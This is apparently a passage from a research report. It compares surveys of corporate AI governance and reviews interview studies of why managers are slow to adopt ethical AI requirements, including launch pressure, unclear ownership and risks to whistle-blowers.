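The security research firm IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search asked security chiefs who was accountable for AI governance in their companies. Hinton (2026) reports in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* that between 15% and 19% of them, depending on company size, said no single executive was. Where one executive was accountable, it was most often the security chief in companies with revenue below $1 billion, the chief information officer in those with $1 billion to $10 billion, and a head of AI in the largest.

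In the AI Index survey, 5% of organisations said that no business function had primary responsibility for AI governance, down from 9% a year earlier.

These results can all be true. Suppose the CV company makes its board's audit committee responsible for AI risk, gives the daily work to its legal department, and has two executives share the decisions. In the IBM and AI Index surveys, it would count as having someone responsible, but in the IANS survey it would count as having no owner.

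Boards that are responsible for AI may also do little to govern it. The accounting firm Grant Thornton found that three in four boards had approved major AI investments, but only 52% had set clear expectations for governing AI. *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (Axios, 2026) reports that the firm surveyed 950 senior business leaders in February and March. Executives below the board may have the opposite problem, as IBM (2026) found in another survey that two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

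### Requirements that bind projects

In EY's September survey, 47% of respondents said their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports the same figure. Since 98% had a policy, at least 45% must have had both a policy and a known bypass, though some may have adopted the policy afterwards. But 26% of respondents also said their company could not detect unauthorised AI agents on its own systems, so they could not have known about every case.

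EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a survey of a group closer to software companies: 500 leaders, from directors upwards, at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders could, on their own authority, stop a high-priority or revenue-generating project that failed the company's safety and ethical standards. Another 42% said this would need the board or the chief executive. Respondents also reported that 52% of AI projects started by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight, so ethics leaders may not have had the chance to stop them.

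EY did not report how often anyone had used the power to stop a project, and a leader who formally has that power may never risk using it against a profitable product.

There is some evidence that governance affects companies' work. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents in a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project. This suggests that companies do not simply ignore the requirements, but respondents could truthfully give the same answer whether a team had spent an afternoon on a form or had to redesign its product.

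Many of the rules may have little to do with ethics. A company can have a policy, an owner and a strict release gate without testing whether its product treats women and men alike. In the AI Index survey, 71% of organisations were actively reducing the risk of inaccurate output and 61% were working on cybersecurity, but only 22% were working on equity and fairness, down from 29% the year before. Only 30% considered equity and fairness a relevant risk.

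Companies can also struggle to enforce rules on AI agents, which are software that can act on its own. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), only 6% of 1,754 business and government leaders said their organisation could monitor most or all of its AI agents, detect problems and recover from them. In the same survey, 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions.

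### Decisions that changed

Neely reports that 92% of organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that these reviews changed decisions about deployment. This is the most encouraging of EY's figures because it concerns what happened to actual systems. But Neely does not say how many organisations held such reviews or how many decisions the reviews changed. A company that found a problem in one of 50 reviews would also count the same as one that found problems in all of them.

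In the IBM survey, four in five executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Of those organisations, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response, which is about 32% of everyone surveyed. Nordqvist points out that an organisation with an unchanged policy may still have retrained its staff or repaired the software. A company could also rewrite its policy after an incident and continue to sell the same product.

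The 80% figure is far higher than the 8% of organisations that reported an AI incident in the AI Index survey. Stanford HAI's definition required harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. IBM counted agent failures, exposed data, security breaches and wrong decisions by AI. If the CV tool wrongly ranked a batch of applicants and a recruiter noticed before rejecting anyone, the company might report an incident to IBM but not to Stanford.

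A question's wording can also affect how cautious companies appear. IBM asked what organisations do when they want to deploy AI before their governance is ready, and found that 56% continue within agreed risk limits and 33% wait. EY reported that 85% of technology companies put speed to market first, while 15% put "exhaustive" vetting and "total" regulatory alignment first. Few managers would choose EY's second description, even if their company checks its riskiest products carefully.

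### Maturity models

A maturity model places organisations on a scale from having done nothing about a problem to handling it well. In *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly et al., 2024), researchers from Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture built one from the seven requirements in the EU guidelines, with additions for governance, leadership and culture. They used it to survey 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024.

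Each organisation received two scores from 0 to 100, each corresponding to one of five levels. The organisational score covers processes, such as how a company identifies risks and buys AI from suppliers. Each process earns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points depending on how developed it is, and the score is the average of these points. The operational score covers specific measures, such as reducing bias. A measure earns 100 points if it is fully in operation and 0 otherwise.

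Separating the scores is useful because a company can have impressive committees but untested products. However, the two scales give different credit for unfinished work, so a company halfway through everything would score 50 for organisation and 0 for operations. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies need to close a gap between planning and execution, but their scoring would make such a gap look wider.

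The operational score also includes only the risks that a company considers relevant. Suppose the CV company considers only privacy relevant and has four of five privacy measures in full operation. It scores 80, which is level 4, "managed". If an employee then persuades the executives that discrimination is a risk too, and none of five fairness measures is ready, the score falls to 40, or level 3, even though the company is more aware of its problems and its tool is no worse.

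The McKinsey scale in the AI Index has four levels, and even the lowest requires a company to have developed basic practices. The average rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025, which means most organisations were still introducing their practices. Level 2 on this scale does not correspond to level 2 on the other scale, where a company may still be considering its options.

### Why the figures cannot simply be compared

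The surveys reached different people, and most of their sponsors sell services to companies that want to govern AI.

| Survey | Who answered | Size of company | What the sponsor or partner sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, September 2026 | 202 decision-makers in the US | Worth over $1 billion | Auditing and consulting |
| EY, March 2026 | 500 leaders at US technology companies | At least 5,000 employees | Auditing and consulting |
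| IBM, October 2026 | 3,221 executives in Europe and the Middle East | At least 1,000 employees | AI technology and consulting |
| IANS and Artico, 2026 | 514 security chiefs | About half had revenue under $1 billion | Security advice and executive recruitment |
| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | 1,000 top executives worldwide | Revenue of about $500 million or more | Consulting (Accenture) |

A consulting firm that reports a governance gap can sell its services to the companies that have one. It chooses the survey questions and the headline results, though its commercial interest does not mean that it invents the answers. The recruitment firm Artico has a similar interest, since companies that have not yet appointed anyone are potential clients.

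Executives may also give honest answers that are wrong. An executive at the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed could have reported its responsible AI templates and training without knowing how rarely they came up in project meetings. EY gives a margin of error of four percentage points for its technology survey, but this does not cover such mistakes.

Most of the samples consist mainly of large companies, which can afford lawyers and specialists. Reuel and colleagues also left out companies that neither identified specific AI risks nor expected AI regulation within five years, and these were probably the least prepared. Their results therefore tend to overstate how prepared companies are as a whole.

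Many respondents also use AI without building it. A bank's AI policy might only tell staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot, whereas the maker of a CV tool needs a policy on what it may sell. According to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), 30% of organisations that did not yet use AI were already working on AI governance, even though they had no AI product to change.

### What can be concluded in spite of this

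Changes between years of the same survey are easier to trust than differences between surveys, because the questions and the sponsor's interests stay much the same. In the AI Index survey, more companies had policies and designated owners for AI governance in 2025 than in 2024, and average maturity rose in every region covered. Fewer companies worked on fairness over the same period, so the spread of governance did not necessarily lead to more work on fairness.

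EY's September survey is also good evidence that large companies adopt policies more readily than they enforce them. The same executives reported both the policies and the bypassing of them, so differences between samples cannot explain the contrast. Executives also have little reason to exaggerate how often their own company breaks its rules.

There is much less evidence on software companies. EY's technology survey covers only very large American ones, and Vakkuri and colleagues' figures are more than six years old. None of these surveys measures the share of software companies that have changed or stopped a product because of an ethical requirement.

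Researchers could find out more by checking documents as well as asking executives. BSI tried a version of this, analysing more than 100 annual reports from multinationals with help from AI, alongside two polls of business leaders, according to insideHPC's *Firms ‘Sleepwalking’ into AI Crisis* (2025). But companies write annual reports for investors and choose what to include, so release records would be better evidence. A researcher could ask a company which product it last changed because of an ethical requirement, then compare what the team had planned to release with what it released.

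Neely suggests that executives ask a similar question about their own reviews, and treats the answer "never" as a sign that nobody has tested the policy. That suspicion is fair for a company with hundreds of AI products, but a company with two simple ones may not yet have had a reason to stop either.

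## What slows uptake among senior managers

EY's September survey found that companies with an AI policy sometimes bypass it to meet a deadline, so obstacles must remain even after a company adopts one. One is the missing business case. Most of what researchers know about the others comes from interviews with employees, and the largest collection is the August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues.

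Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some studies combined methods. Because only two ran controlled experiments, the review is weak evidence of which remedies work, though it is good evidence of which obstacles people describe. Nearly all the studies mention a lack of support from the organisation, which Deng and colleagues consider perhaps the most prominent problem.

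### Launch dates and targets

Executives and product managers usually have to meet launch dates and numerical targets. An ethical check can delay the launch and seldom improves the numbers, so a manager who skips it is more likely to meet both. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in large technology and consulting companies, drawing on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics.

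Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics workers and liked the idea of taking part, but resisted when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Leaders set these dates partly to beat investors' expectations. A former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical issue got in the way of someone's product.

Targets had a similar effect. Companies often judged their success mainly by a "North Star" metric, such as the number of monthly users. At one company that depended on keeping users engaged, anyone who wanted to slow the product down had to prove that leaving it alone would cost more money than restraining it. An intern had to look for such proof and did not think he saw any while he was there.

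Deng and colleagues found the same pressure in studies from 2024 and 2025. Employees had to fit their work into schedules and budgets that product teams had set, and some had time only for superficial bias tests. Others avoided responsible AI and chose work with more resources.

Ethics workers reported better experiences when they joined a project during its design. One rarely used the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. That approach suits the CV tool, because wrongly rejecting a good applicant is a product error as well as an ethical one. It would not help with the bus company's discount pass, which embarrasses passengers even though it works well.

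A more direct remedy is to change the targets. Someone once told one interviewee that persuading the chief executive to adopt a North Star metric on fairness "would have just changed everything". A few companies have introduced performance targets for documentation, but these apply to the people who write the documents, and the board may still judge the executives above them by launches and revenue.

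### Unclear ownership

When several departments share responsibility for an ethical requirement, each can reasonably assume that another is dealing with it. Viganò, Hauser and colleagues found this in Switzerland (*Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, 2025). Between June and September 2024, they interviewed nine professionals in jobs related to responsible AI and two academics who advise companies, then discussed the findings in a workshop with 13 people from companies and universities.

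Responsibility was usually spread across legal, IT and digital responsibility teams, with little involvement from top management. At the CV-screening company, lawyers might check that the tool is legal and the IT department that it is secure, while nobody compares how often it shortlists women and men. A lawyer who noticed a difference might have no developers to work on it.

Responsibility for AI ethics was already unclear in some workplaces in late 2019, when Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). One said colleagues responded to the subject by asking "Whose job is this?" Eleven of the 26 did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official duties. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 54 people who worked on AI. When asked who in their company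 should be responsible for ethical design, about a quarter chose everyone involved, and only 13% chose the executive team. Making everyone responsible does not settle who can pay for a test or postpone a release.

Even a clear owner can lose track of a requirement when the company reorganises. The intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already attempted. Ethics workers who relied on personal relationships had to rebuild them. Writing a guideline down also does not ensure that employees understand it the same way. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026) reports that employees at the Nordic broadcaster TV 2 interpreted the same general AI guidelines differently.

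Bias is also harder to trace in products built on another company's model. If the CV company buys its language model, it may know little about the model's training data, while the model's developer never sees the applicants, so each has only part of the information it would need to find the cause of a bias. Deng and colleagues expect such problems to grow as more companies build on generative AI.

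Viganò and colleagues sorted the obstacles by how much control a company has over them and how easily it can observe them. They judged roles, budgets and procedures to be the most controllable, since executives can put someone in charge without waiting for a new law or a change in the market. These judgments are their own interpretation of a small pilot study, and some of their interviewees worked for firms that sell advice on AI ethics or compliance. Roles, budgets and procedures are still a sensible place to start, although a new job title does not give its holder informal influence over other managers.

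### What executives do not know

There is much less direct evidence about executives' knowledge than about their employees'. The Finnish interviews suggest that executives' understanding is patchy, and a few details from other studies show how that could slow uptake.

Viganò and colleagues found that companies often underestimate the time and money that responsible AI takes. One interviewee warned that a company can't finish the work in a couple of weeks by bringing in experts. Another described people who believe that adding some privacy technology will take care of everything. An executive who expects a short project will budget for one, and may conclude that the project has failed when it needs more money.

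Executives can also be unaware of ethical problems in their own division. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team and saw no need to. He said he had never noticed an ethical problem around a launch, and that such issues rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He may not have known about the criticism, or may not have wanted to discuss it with a researcher.

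Employees do not always help executives understand fairness tests. Deng and colleagues report that technical staff often lack training in presenting test results to business managers, while many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to turn broad goals into instructions for developers. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked. For the CV tool, one measure gave a ratio of 0.73 and another gave 1, so an executive who saw only the second figure would have no reason to ask for the first.

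Researchers have responded with training, mentoring and reports that explain technical results to non-technical readers. Deng and colleagues recommend regular training for each role instead of a single course for new employees. This should help executives ask better questions, but there is little experimental evidence on whether it leads them to fund more ethical requirements.

### Concerns that never reach a decision-maker

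Senior managers cannot act on problems that nobody reports. In the survey by Morley and colleagues, fewer than two-thirds of respondents were confident they knew whom to approach with an ethical concern, and fewer than two-thirds were confident the company would listen.

Some employees found their own ways to reach senior people. One person interviewed by Rakova and colleagues took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential coworkers. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out. These methods sometimes worked, but they required an unusually persistent employee and a problem that looked bad in a screenshot.

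The people with the least access to executives may see problems first. AI companies often pay outside contractors to label the data their systems learn from. Deng and colleagues found that these workers had few ways to object to labelling instructions that might be biased, and that their observations rarely reached decision-makers. If the CV company told contractors to mark career breaks as a weakness, a contractor could see the effect on parents long before the company tested its tool. But she might work for a supplier and have no contact with anyone at the company.

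Companies have made some progress with user complaints. Several recent studies describe companies that record these complaints and product failures in internal databases, or pass them from customer service to the people who audit AI systems. By then the product is in use, so the company learns about the harm after it has happened.

Discussions at a workshop where Rakova and colleagues presented their early results led to recommendations for improving communication between levels of a company and giving people at different levels a veto. A 2024 proposal would create "algorithm review boards", modelled on the committees that approve medical research. Deng and colleagues report that such boards are still rare and often lack clear authority or money.

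A concern raised by someone without authority can reach the right person and still change nothing. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The figure does not show how many recommendations each auditor made, but it suggests that a better reporting channel will solve only part of the problem.

### Small companies and the start-up study

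Engineers in a start-up can easily talk to the chief executive, but the company may have nobody to spare for work on responsible AI. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups struggled more than large companies to support responsible AI. In one of the studies, from 2021, people in small firms saw the value of testing for bias but had little time for it while trying to keep the business alive.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos tried to deal with this at a start-up that makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers. About ten people worked in development and related roles. Its products were not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future products were. Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer.

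Jarvers and his co-author extracted 14 requirements from the Act, and Jarvers adapted them to the company in two meetings with its chief technology officer. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner discussed them in a 90-minute workshop. The leadership thought it could spare no more time than that. Jarvers fitted the workshop into a strategy meeting for which remote staff were already travelling to the office.

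The participants noted what they already did about each requirement and suggested what to do next. They then placed their suggestions on a chart by likely benefit and effort needed. Their reactions fell into three groups.

| How the team saw the requirement | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| It matched something they wanted | Automatic records of what the AI system does | They installed a monitoring tool that also helps them trace errors customers report |
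| They already met it | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | A check confirmed this, so they only had to document it |
| It seemed to serve auditors | Technical documentation and formal risk management | They rated both as high effort and low benefit |

Jarvers and the chief technology officer turned the results into a 12-month plan, and the actions went onto the same task list as ordinary development work. This made ethical and legal work one of the company's priorities, which many of the employees in larger companies had struggled to achieve.

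The workshop also changed some attitudes. One participant saw governance "less like a necessary evil" afterwards, and another had not realised how much the law overlapped with the company's own interests. Yet in a survey after the workshop, seven of the eight agreed that governance competes with product improvements for limited time and resources. The team had no additional developers, although it had a plan, a supportive executive and a better understanding of the rules.

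The researchers had set aside the requirements that mainly concern leadership, such as the allocation of resources, so the workshop was unlikely to remove that competition. The team also struggled to find useful ways to address data governance, because it used other companies' models instead of training its own. In the Act, data governance includes checking data for bias, so one of the requirements closest to fairness seemed among the least relevant.

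The study covered only the first eight weeks of the 12-month plan. Participants knew that the colleague reading their survey answers had organised the workshop, which may have made them kinder about it. The seven answers about competition for resources are more convincing for that reason, since a governance officer would not hope to hear them. The company was also better prepared than most start-ups, with two management certificates and a governance officer. A firm without these would probably find the plan harder to carry out.

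### The risk to employees who speak up

Employees who raise ethical concerns may put their careers at risk. If promotion depends on launches and targets, anyone who delays a launch harms their colleagues' prospects as well as their own. Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers usually had no formal authority, so they had to persuade people who could resent them for it. One worker said that being "very loud" about slowing a product down was risky because the company's process didn't provide for it.

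Another interviewee had started the AI ethics work at his company and later left. He expected to have to be the whistle-blower if a serious problem appeared near a launch, and he saw no protection for anyone in that position. He thought the people companies were asking to recommend cancelling a product were not senior enough to make such decisions.

Many interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. People from these groups were often more committed to the work because they had experienced discrimination themselves. Several interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. Morley and colleagues' interviewees referred to the same case, so one well-known departure may have made employees at other companies more cautious.

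There is serious evidence for this barrier, but it is hard to measure. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four participants refused to be recorded. The study may therefore have missed the most worried employees, although people with a bad experience may also have been more eager to talk. Nobody compared the promotions of employees who had raised concerns with those of similar colleagues who had not.

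Morley and colleagues suggest requiring AI companies to have a whistle-blowing policy that outsiders can audit, and say trade unions might be able to protect employees who speak publicly. Two studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues call for ways to report concerns outside the company. The start-up's approach was more modest. Its developers proposed what to do, so the governance officer no longer had to argue for it alone. This would help less if someone wanted to stop a product that the rest of the team was eager to release.

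Half of the respondents to Morley and colleagues' survey said they would leave their job if a product they were working on made them ethically uncomfortable. Many of them would probably stay in practice. If the others left, the company would lose the people who had noticed the problem.

### What has changed since the earlier studies

The studies by Rakova, Morley and Ali and their colleagues describe companies from about 2019 to 2022. The 2026 review suggests that some of the barriers have since become easier to overcome.

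| Barrier | Earlier evidence | What the 2026 review found |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers do the work | 11 of 26 people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues | Eased: paid specialists are more common, though teams are short of staff |
| Companies act only after bad publicity | The usual pattern in the same interviews | Partly eased: more teams look for bias early in a project |
| Practical tools are scarce | 13% had used ethical design specifications and 28% wanted them, according to Morley and colleagues | Partly eased: employees use more tools, but many tools do not fit their product |
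| Responsibility is unclear | Both of these studies | Partly eased: more companies have committees and formal roles, but gaps remain |
| Launches come first | Ali and colleagues | Unchanged |
| Speaking up is risky | Ali and colleagues | No clear improvement: burnout and insecure posts still appear |

These comparisons are rough because the studies covered different companies and people. The review's 161 studies also include the one by Rakova and colleagues, so the review is not an independent check on their findings. The pattern is still plausible, because the barriers that have eased most are those a company can address without changing which products it releases or when, for example by hiring a specialist or downloading a toolkit.

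### Lack of knowledge or lack of reasons

One explanation for slow uptake is that managers lack knowledge and tools. An interviewee told Morley and colleagues, "we want to do the right thing, we just don't know what that is". If this is the main problem, companies need training, clearer guidance and tools designed for their products. The other explanation is that managers know enough to begin but have too little reason to. In that case they need different targets, legal duties, customers who ask questions, or colleagues with the power to stop a release.

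Most studies in the review mention a lack of expertise and most mention low priority, so counting studies does not settle which is the bigger obstacle. Trends over time are more informative. Awareness has grown and tools have spread since 2019, yet employees still describe much the same priorities. If a lack of tools had been the main obstacle, those priorities should have shifted more.

In the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, the governance team coached people individually as well as giving them templates and training, but data scientists still did the minimum. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of motivation rather than of guidance. However, they studied data scientists, and executives may differ.

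The same researchers then showed that information can itself give people a reason to act. They used a language model to write short, surprising stories about harm that a participant's own system might cause. In one story, maintenance software delays repairs to a lift because only one disabled employee uses it, and the lift traps him for hours. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary ones, and identified more kinds of harm. But the participants had no launch date to meet, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone later changed a product.

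The evidence suggests that senior managers are slow to adopt ethical requirements mainly because they lack reasons to do so. One of the people Viganò and colleagues interviewed imagined being a business manager who badly wanted to finish a project, and said, "I might consider ways to circumvent such checks". A manager who thinks like this already knows what the checks are for. Regulation has had more visible effects on budgets than training has. Morley and colleagues concluded that the law was the main reason to spend money on ethical design, and Deng and colleagues found that companies often assign staff and money to responsible AI in anticipation of regulation. At the start-up, too, the leaders decided to prepare for the AI Act before the workshop took place.

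This conclusion relies heavily on employees' accounts, and employees may see a manager's priorities more easily than the gaps in the manager's knowledge. Executives interviewed in confidence might admit to more confusion than their staff suspect.

A reason to act does not guarantee good work either. Deng and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Lauren Edelman showing that American companies responded to laws against discrimination by setting up human resources procedures. Courts accepted these procedures as evidence of good faith, even where employees' treatment had not changed. Executives who pay for a bias test because the law requires it therefore still need to know enough to question the measure it uses.
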